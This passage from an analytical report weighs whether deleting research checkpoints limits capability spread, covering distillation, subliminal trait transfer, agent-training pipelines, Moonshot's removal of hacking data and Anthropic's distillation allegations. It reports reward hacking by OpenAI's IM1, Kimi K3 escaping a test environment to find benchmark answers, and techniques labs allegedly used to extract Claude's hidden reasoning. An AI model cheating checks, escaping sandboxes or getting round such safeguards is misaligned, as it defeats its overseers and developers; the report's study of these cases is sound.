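| Fine-tuning on the examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher on every test, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap was smallest on MATH-500, where both models scored near the maximum.

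Smaller models depended on the examples even more. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-weight mathematics model reached 22.3%, while a distilled model of the same size, from a newer Qwen generation, reached 55.5%. This fits the learning rule, under which a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong but can still learn from a saved solution.

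So a rival with a small model and limited computing power may gain little from the training recipe alone, but if it also has the trajectories, it can skip the most expensive part of training. The objection to the proposal assumes that another developer needs enough computing power and capable engineers to use a recipe, and trajectories reduce the need for both.

DeepSeek adds that distillation is economical, but that exceeding current capabilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

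### When the teacher no longer exists

Fine-tuning on saved examples doesn't require access to the model that generated them. DeepSeek could have deleted R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev2 as soon as it finished the dataset and still trained the same R1 and the same six small models.

Something close to this has already happened from the public's point of view. DeepSeek describes the 800,000 examples as R1's, but it also says the reasoning examples came from the checkpoint from the first round of reinforcement learning, which is Dev2. It released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six small models, but not Dev2. People who run the small models therefore benefit from Dev2's skill but cannot obtain Dev2 itself.

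The dataset is also easier to move than a model. Its examples average 5,355 tokens (short pieces of text), for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. If a token takes roughly four bytes, that is 17 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. R1's weights would take 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. However, a thief who takes the examples still has to train a model on them.

How much of the teacher's ability survives its deletion depends on who has its examples. DeepSeek could train the teacher's own base model on them, and lost nothing measurable. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the examples scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1, and trailed by more in programming contests. The owner of a saved dataset also has the teacher's answers only to problems it has already solved, and can't get answers to new ones. For the lab that ran the experiment, though, deleting the teacher and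 keeping its outputs is nearly the same as keeping the teacher.

### Specialists distilled into one model

DeepSeek has since made temporary teachers a regular stage of its training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned separate specialist models from one base checkpoint in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each specialist received a large amount of reinforcement learning, and the specialists then wrote the training data for the final model. DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that models trained on this data performed only marginally below the specialists and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. It kept GRPO but dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the four answers above would now have advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

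V4 goes about it differently. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that it replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The student writes its own trajectories, and the teachers supply the probabilities that they would have given to each possible next token. Training then minimises

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from that teacher's. Say that the student has edited the billing program and gives equal chances to running the tests and to submitting the patch, while a coding teacher would give 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Training reduces it by moving the student towards running the tests.

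This method needs the teachers' weights until the student has finished training, because nobody can know in advance what the student will write. DeepSeek keeps the weights in central storage and loads them when required. If a lab had to delete a research checkpoint before it began training any successor, it could not use the checkpoint for on-policy distillation and would have to use saved examples instead, as with V3.2. If the lab could wait until the successor was ready, the rule would achieve very little. A promise to delete a model "after study" doesn't specify which of these deadlines applies.

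### How far this carries over to long agent tasks

R1 is weak evidence about agents. It could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. R1 was only modestly better than V3 at repairing real programs (49.2% against 42.0% on a standard benchmark). Nearly all of the 800,000 examples consist of one question and one answer, whereas an agent's trajectory may include hundreds of commands and replies.

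V3.2 is closer to the case in question, because three of its six specialist domains involve agents. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, solved 80.6% of the tasks on the same program-repair benchmark, close to the 80.8% solved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So a pipeline built on temporary specialists can produce a capable agent. Neither result isolates distillation's contribution, because DeepSeek doesn't publish the agent specialists' own scores and V3.2 had further reinforcement learning after distillation.

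Imitation from saved trajectories may work less well on long tasks, because a student that issues a slightly different command from its teacher gets a different reply and could soon be in a situation that no saved trajectory covers. If it had a 98% chance of staying on familiar ground at each step, it would have only a 13% chance of doing so for 100 steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher assess the situations the student actually reaches, which is impossible once the teacher has been deleted. The student can still learn to recover through reinforcement learning if the lab has kept the environments.

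*Agentic-OPD* (November 2026) offers some direct evidence that old checkpoints are worth keeping for agent tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model lose abilities it had earlier in the same run, and *Agentic-OPD* restores them by using the earlier checkpoints as teachers. On search tasks, this raised the accuracy of three small models by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points over GRPO alone. Performance also improved in the other agent domains tested, including running code. A comparison method that used the student's own model as the teacher, with extra information, stayed within about a point of the untrained model, so the old weights apparently held something that was hard to recover in other ways. The models had only 3 to 7 billion weights, so the size of the benefit for frontier models is unknown.

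Agent skills may also be narrower than reasoning skills. When DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to code and search, V3.2's scores on three other tests of tool use did not improve, but they did when it trained the model on a wide range of synthetic tasks. Training on a deleted model's coding trajectories would therefore probably produce a good coding agent, but not necessarily a generally autonomous one.

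### Traits that filtering can miss

A lab might want to keep a research checkpoint's useful trajectories and remove the dangerous ones. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that filtering could fail even if the lab recognised every dangerous passage.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. A prompt tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers like 845, 778, 982, and its output never mentions cats. A student model fine-tuned on that output still sometimes picks up the obsession, and shows it even when no one asks for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in one of Google's small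 Gemma models.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model; Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the base models differed. A short calculation shows why the base model would matter. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. With different base models, J differs between the teacher and student, so this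 guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation holds only for small changes, and a round of reinforcement learning isn't small. Still, DeepSeek's pipelines meet the main condition, which is that teacher and student share a base model. Dev2 and Dev3 both came from V3-Base, and the V3.2 specialists shared a base with the final model, though the Qwen and Llama students had different bases. If subliminal learning matters in practice, the lab that trained the research checkpoint is more exposed to it than a rival who steals the filtered data.

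Researchers disagree about whether it matters. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. If so, the effect would be less of a risk for a lab that updates all of a model's weights. The results on OpenAI's models can't settle this, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

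Cheating could also pass to the next model by a more ordinary route, which deserves at least as much attention. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training that contributed to IM1. Rejection sampling keeps whatever passes the check, so a trajectory that passes by cheating would enter the next model's training data with the method written out in full. This route needs no hidden signal and would work on any base model.

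### Deleting the trajectories as well

The lab could delete the trajectories too, but R1's starter set suggests that it would have to delete nearly all of them. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, and 59.0% after DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples. Some of that jump may reflect practice at answering in the expected format, and both people and V3 had polished the examples. But a few thousand solutions can evidently transfer a good part of a skill, and a research team might keep about that many as a modest sample.

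Deleting everything would also defeat much of the experiment's purpose. OpenAI traced IM1's cheating by reading trajectories, and the outside investigators worked from transcripts. If the company had destroyed these records along with the weights, it would have had only its staff's memories and what they had already written down, and outsiders could not have checked either. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it is very hard to judge whether these systems are risky unless developers share much of how they build them.

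A lab could delete the successful trajectories and keep the failures, which are less useful to imitate and which rejection sampling doesn't use. Reinforcement learning also uses failures, but mainly the model's own. DeepSeek leaves out failed attempts that differ too much from what the current model would write, because they can destabilise training. However, the trajectories investigators most want to see are often successes in which the agent passed the tests by cheating. The lab would have to keep some of those, preferably only a few, and encrypted.

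It could also delete the reasoning and keep the final answers, which would make the data less valuable, though perhaps not worthless. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a distillation method that uses a teacher's visible solutions, without its weights or hidden reasoning. However, the method asks the teacher to expand its own brief solutions, so someone with only a deleted model's short answers would need another model to fill in the steps.

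Finding every copy of a trajectory is also difficult. DeepSeek's system for running agents records each command and its result in a permanent log, so that an interrupted job can resume and engineers can replay any past session. A second log stores the text as the model generates it, and the fine-tuning datasets contain further copies. OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint for six days, and trajectories are smaller and more numerous than checkpoints, and more useful to people in their daily work. Once trajectories are public, the lab cannot control them. DeepSeek noticed that the web pages it had collected to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says it did not include intentionally.

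Even if a lab destroyed R1-Zero and every solution it wrote, the lab would still have V3-Base, the questions, the checking software and the settings. DeepSeek's original run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours and cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not counting V3-Base or the failed experiments. Running it again would produce a slightly different model with much the same abilities, so the deletion would set the lab back a little over eight days.

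Agent trajectories should take longer to replace than maths solutions, because each attempt has to run real software and wait for the results. DeepSeek did little agent training for R1 for this reason. By V3.2, it was spending more than a tenth as much on post-training as on the initial training of the model. Deleting agent trajectories would therefore delay a successor for longer, but the delay would be much shorter for anyone who still had the environments.

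## Kimi K2 and the published methods for training agents

A lab that deletes a model and its trajectories can produce new ones if it still has the environments, and so can anyone else who knows how to build such environments. Much of that knowledge is public. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights designed for agent work. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained the model, including how it made practice tasks in bulk without connecting the model to real customers or businesses.

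### Tools, tasks and simulated customers

An agent acts by calling programs known as tools, such as a calendar or a payment system. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then used language models to generate over 20,000 invented ones. The models divided broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into narrower uses and wrote tool descriptions for each use.

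Moonshot made thousands of agents by combining the tools with different written instructions, and generated tasks for each agent. Every task came with a rubric that set out what counted as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way. For example, if an agent working for an airline had to move a customer's flight to Friday, the rubric might require it to look up the new fare, get the customer's approval before changing the booking, and leave the customer with exactly one valid ticket.

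One language model plays the customer, with a set personality and writing style, and another simulates the airline's booking system. The simulator updates its records after every action, so a seat that the agent books is no longer free later. It also makes some actions fail or only partly succeed. At the end, a language model judges the trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only the trajectories that meet the success criteria. DeepSeek filtered R1's training examples on the same principle.

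According to Bai and colleagues, the pipeline can generate tens of thousands of training examples. Moonshot fine-tuned K2 on such data, along with answers from its older K1.5 model and in-house specialist models. Some of K2's skill therefore comes from earlier models, much as some of R1's does.

A simulator can make mistakes, such as accepting a booking for February 31, and an agent could learn to rely on them. For programming tasks, Moonshot also ran real code on isolated computers, where tests give a more dependable result.

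### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that software can check: maths, logic puzzles, following precise instructions and programming. It measured how often the fine-tuned model solved each maths or logic problem and kept those of moderate difficulty. The learning rule compares each answer's score with the average score for answers to the same problem, as DeepSeek's does.

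For software work, Moonshot turned bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub into environments with tests. Its system can run more than 10,000 of these isolated environments at once. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the system pauses unfinished ones and resumes them in the next round. *Kimi K2* also describes software that sends updated weights to every machine in under 30 seconds, and Moonshot has published the code.

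Other tasks, such as creative writing, have no test to run. For these, K2 ranks its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics, and Moonshot keeps training K2's judgement on tasks with checkable results. Some rubrics are meant to stop the model from gaming its score, and Moonshot separately checks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Given the cheating that OpenAI found in IM1's training, these safeguards may be among the parts of the method most worth spreading.

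K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. The benchmark, on which R1 scored 49.2%, consists of 500 real software bugs to repair. The table compares two ways of running it. In the first, the model follows a fixed procedure and writes one repair without running tests. In the second, it acts as an agent that can run commands and edit files.

| Model | Fixed procedure (%) | Acting as an agent (%) |
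|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7 |

V3 is a useful comparison because its architecture is similar to K2's, although K2 is larger and was trained on different text. Acting as an agent raised K2's score by 14 points and V3's by about two, and lowered Qwen3's by five. That is roughly what we would expect if Moonshot's agentic training had worked. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and Bai and colleagues credit the synthetic data with significant improvements in tool use without giving a figure.

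### From a working program to a trained agent

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) published the tasks, trajectories and software from *SWE-smith* as well as the method, so readers can follow one task from start to finish. Real bugs that come with good tests are scarce, and each one usually needs its own carefully prepared environment, so the researchers introduced bugs into working programs instead.

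The billing program from earlier, once repaired, would go through these steps:

1. An agent installs the program on an isolated computer and runs its tests. A person then checks the installation and sets up software to read the test results, which takes about eight minutes per program.
2. Software introduces a fault, for example by deleting the condition that deals with short months.
3. The tests run again. The test for January 31 used to pass and now fails, so the researchers keep the task. If every test still passed, they would throw it away.
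4. A language model reads the change, the failing test and its output, and writes a fault report like one that a user might submit.
5. A stronger model, the teacher, gets the broken program and the report and has up to 75 steps to repair it. The researchers save the trajectory if the tests pass.
6. They fine-tune a smaller model on the saved trajectories.

Yang and colleagues also introduced bugs by asking a language model to rewrite a function from its description, by undoing past changes to a program, and by combining several bugs. They produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python programs. This cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours, not counting the teacher's attempts or the training.

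The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their main teacher model. They collected 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. They then limited how often any one task could appear, which left 5,016 attempts. Fine-tuning on these raised a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while the teacher scored 58.2%.

The student often got stuck. It repeated similar commands at least ten times in a row in more than a quarter of its trajectories, compared with under 4% of Claude's. This may be an example of the problem described earlier, where a student drifts into situations that no saved trajectory covers. Reinforcement learning might have helped, but Yang and colleagues used only fine-tuning.

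Later results are much better. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (February 2026), published seven months after Moonshot's report, describes a large set of tasks built from real code. Training on these tasks raised the score of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights from 22.0% to 64.0%. That nearly matched K2's score, with a model about 3% of K2's size. The Qwen model started from a stronger base than the SWE-smith student, so better tasks explain only part of its lead over that student's 40.2%.

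The two papers disagree about how useful artificial faults are. In a controlled comparison, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found SWE-smith's tasks slightly less useful than those of SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real faults. Yang and colleagues had found their own tasks better by about eight points, but they compared their student with one that another group had trained using different agent software, so the later result is probably more reliable. Real faults seem to be worth collecting, and GitHub has many of them.

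### Where the methods went

Moonshot based K2 partly on public work. Bai and colleagues say their pipeline was inspired by ACEBench, a test of tool use that comes with a method for generating data, and K2's architecture follows DeepSeek-V3's. Several later developers describe components similar to K2's, but it is harder to show that they took anything from it.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a wide range of synthetic agent tasks in late 2025. In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described environments for debugging, terminal commands, web development and general tool use, and a coding agent trained across about 120,000 of them. The pipeline closest to Moonshot's is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November. Its developers supply only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and software builds a working environment with multi-step tasks. They also use simulated tools and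 customers, and they leave one to three necessary details out of some tasks so that the agent has to ask for them. Despite the model's name, its developers credit Somerstep and colleagues, rather than Moonshot, for a scenario generator that they adapted for part of the pipeline.

These similarities don't show copying, because all of the developers faced the same shortage of real agent data and could read the earlier work that Moonshot had read. Independent invention matters at least as much as borrowing for the deletion proposal, because a method that several labs arrive at separately will spread even if any one of them keeps its work secret.

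MiMo's developers also found that training a coding agent at this scale improved its performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. When DeepSeek trained V3.2 on code and search alone, the gains did not carry over to other tool use in this way. The difference might come from the amount of training or the choice of tests. If the MiMo result holds more widely, a rival lab could get a fairly general agent from software environments alone, which are easy to check and have plenty of public raw material.

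Borrowing is easier to identify in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the report on a model from June 2026, because it names its sources for many design choices. The arrangement of the model's attention layers follows Google's Gemma 3, and another part of the architecture comes from Nvidia. Microsoft cites both DeepSeek and Moonshot for the decision to begin with a particular kind of layer. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in a single model. DeepSeek had done something similar with V3.2, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish where Microsoft got the idea.

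Microsoft used no outputs from other companies' models and started reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. MAI-Thinking-1 still solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software engineering. So a developer can train a capable agent without a rival's weights or trajectories, at least if it has Microsoft's resources. The initial training alone ran on 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

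Some companies used Moonshot's models directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, another AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) records that Moonshot had made the model's weights public. These are clearer examples of companies using Moonshot's work than any of the similar pipelines, and they depended on a finished model being available.

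This favours the deletion proposal. A company with only Moonshot's report would have to build the tools, simulators and tasks and train a model on them, whereas Thinking Machines could run K2.5 and save the output. Keeping a research checkpoint private and then deleting it prevents others from taking this shortcut, as long as the lab also keeps the trajectories private.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

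Moonshot has also tested how much a dangerous skill depends on specific training data. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the company's 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026. In October, Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, trained with much more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this training increased.

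Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its post-training. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but that seems generous because some of its practice tasks were about security. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed the security data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model.

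The company then compared the release version with a checkpoint trained with the security data left in. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. For each task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. The checkpoint solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

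The score rose 57.2 points over K3 with the security data and 47.7 points without it, so removing the data left about five-sixths of the improvement. Allowing three attempts makes the loss look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be about 54% with the data, 43% without it and 13% for K3. By that measure, a little over 70% of the improvement remained.

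The experiment cannot cleanly separate what general training contributes to hacking skill from what security data contributes. General training may account for much of the skill, because repairing a program and attacking it both involve reading unfamiliar code, finding a fault, running the program and trying again after a failure. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which may already have learned a good deal about security. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant material, since ordinary software projects contain many security repairs. Security data therefore probably contributes more than the effect of removing it suggests.

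A lab that deletes a dangerous checkpoint has good reason to delete its hacking environments too, since removing the security data raised the failure rate in Moonshot's test from 9.5% to 19.0%. But if the lab keeps its general coding environments and trains another model at the same scale, much of the hacking skill will probably come back.

### How much one more checkpoint would add

A defender of the proposal can argue that one more secret checkpoint would give rivals very little because so much is already public. Moonshot has explained how to generate agent tasks, Yang and colleagues have released software that makes them, and a fairly small model trained on public code repairs programs almost as well as K2. Some of IM1's behaviour also has a public parallel. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.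 If other developers will soon reach the same point on their own, a lab can learn something about safety by studying its checkpoint without speeding them up much.

This argument would be stronger if the published recipes were complete. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, points out that K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three other model families rely on synthetic data for agentic reinforcement learning, but that their developers neither released the data nor described in detail how they made it. The paper reports that this made its own pipeline harder to improve, but the team still built one with synthetic tasks, simulated environments and rubrics.

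Moonshot's K2 report gives the number of tools but not the number of software-engineering tasks, for which it mentions only "a vast amount" of material from GitHub. With K3 the company released more, including tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company published its method for collecting the training datasets but not the datasets themselves.

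The SWE-smith experiments give some idea of how much such details matter. When the researchers told a language model to insert a fault into a function, a small student model trained on the resulting tasks solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified. When they asked the language model to rewrite the function from its description and kept the versions that came out wrong, the student solved 8.8% with the same number of training examples. In another experiment, a student trained on fault reports that included a failing test tried to reproduce the fault before repairing it in 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on reports written by a language model. Including too many solutions to easy tasks also made a student worse.

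A developer who had read only an outline of the method would probably get some of these choices wrong. Yang and colleagues published their findings, but companies usually keep theirs private, and a record of what failed may save a rival more time than a description of what worked. Studying a research checkpoint would add to that record, and public recipes do least to answer this part of the objection.

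Judging by K3.1 Pro, the missing parts can be large. By October, anyone could download K3's weights, read its technical report and use the tools that came with it, but none of this included whatever raised the score on the hacking test from 33.3% to 90.5%. Maier describes Moonshot's announcement as a launch post with no information on training data or computing power. In it, Moonshot credits the general improvement to more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and to a reworked training system that could make steady use of the extra computing. A rival can learn from the post that the approach works, but not how Moonshot made it stable.

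However, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. At least one other lab had therefore reached a similar level by October, so Moonshot's undisclosed improvements may not have given it much of a lead in hacking ability, and their shelf life, in RAND's terms, may have been short.

How much a secret checkpoint adds therefore depends on what the lab uses it to test. If the lab repeats published methods at a larger scale, rivals learn little from the recipe except that the methods still work at that scale. A model like IM1, which OpenAI trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, could add much more. The public examples cover much shorter work. SWE-smith's agents had at most 75 steps, and a single agent worked on each repair.

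A lab could reduce the risk by building its research checkpoint from published methods wherever the study allows. The lab would still learn how an agent of that size behaves, and a leak of the recipe would give other developers less new information. But it could not study a new training method this way.

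## Copying Claude's agent behaviour through its public service

Thinking Machines could train on Kimi K2.5's output because Moonshot had made the weights public. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models. During 2026 it accused seven Chinese companies of using that access, without permission, to collect training data. Copying an agent this way doesn't require the developer's files, and a lab can prevent it by never offering the model to outsiders.

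Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair the billing fault. Claude runs in a data centre, but the billing program usually stays on the programmer's computer. Claude sends a command, software on that computer runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the tests pass. The customer therefore ends up with most of the trajectory. The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *What I learned this week* that developers can't really hide these actions unless customers move their work onto machines the developer controls.

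### What Anthropic alleges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large pools of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

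Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to US Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that the letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as blaming operators "affiliated with Alibaba" and its AI lab, Qwen. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most of the accounts may not have looked suspicious on their own.

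Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
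| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

Alibaba's September figure covers some of the same weeks as the June letter, so adding the two would count many exchanges twice.

An exchange also doesn't always become a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering.

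All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them. Anthropic attributes the traffic using network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check any of this without the logs. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest model outputs. That makes it more likely that such campaigns took place, but it doesn't confirm their size.

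### Replies from China and statements from Washington

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian calls distillation a common technique and the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold China back.

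The Chinese government replied on 27 July, after US officials had threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) says that the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many US companies distil Chinese models. It offers no evidence for the second claim, though Thinking Machines' use of K2.5 is a loose example that didn't require false accounts. The ministry also points to the short gap between American and Chinese releases. A short gap leaves little time to copy the newest American model, but Chinese developers could still have distilled an older one.

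The US government has backed the accusers. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also conceded in the memo that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Defense One (2026) reports.

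The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from September, goes further and calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This is hard to accept as written, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

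### What a customer can record

Customers of the service receive Claude's answers and sequences of actions, but not its weights, the environments Anthropic trained it in, or the reward functions that scored its attempts.

It also leaves out the probabilities behind each choice. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the original, technical sense needs these probabilities and commercial services don't provide them. When the coding teacher gives a 90% chance to running the tests and 10% to submitting the patch, a customer sees only the action it picks. To estimate the 90% to within about six percentage points, or two standard errors, the customer would have to repeat the same situation about 100 times, which gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03. DeepSeek's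 on-policy distillation for V4 uses such probabilities at every token, so it is impractical with a rival's model.

Claude's reasoning is only partly visible to users. Anthropic now has Claude summarise it, because the full text makes better training data. Alibaba allegedly got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Claude's service also returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. In another case, a lab tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

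In its earlier method, described in February, DeepSeek showed Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it. Claude's version may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from a plausible explanation.

Customers can also use Claude to build substitutes for the parts of its training they can't see. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which gives a lab a working reward function without seeing Anthropic's. According to the September report, Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' workspaces from saved conversations. So a company that buys access to a strong model can get help with most of a training recipe, but it still has to run the reinforcement learning itself, on its own model's attempts.

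### Training on what users accept

Dwarkesh describes another source of data for a company that sells a coding tool built on somebody else's model. A user may go back and forth with the tool ten or more times before the code is right. The company saves the version the user finally accepts, which Dwarkesh calls the "gold diff" (a diff is a list of changes to a program). It then trains its own model with reinforcement learning, rewarding changes that resemble the accepted version and penalising the kinds that users rejected.

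In the billing example, Claude's first repair might fix January 31 but break leap years, and its second might work but change the format of every invoice. The user rejects both and accepts the third. A student model that imitated the whole conversation would learn the two mistakes along with the repair, whereas one trained towards the accepted version learns to produce it directly. The company's model could therefore become better at this work than Claude, because the accepted version reflects the user's corrections. This method doesn't need Claude's reasoning, so hiding that reasoning doesn't protect against it. But rewarding resemblance to the accepted version could penalise a good repair that looks different, and users sometimes accept code with faults they haven't noticed.

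### How much the copying contributed

In an outside estimate in February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, but he doubted that it was crucial to either company.

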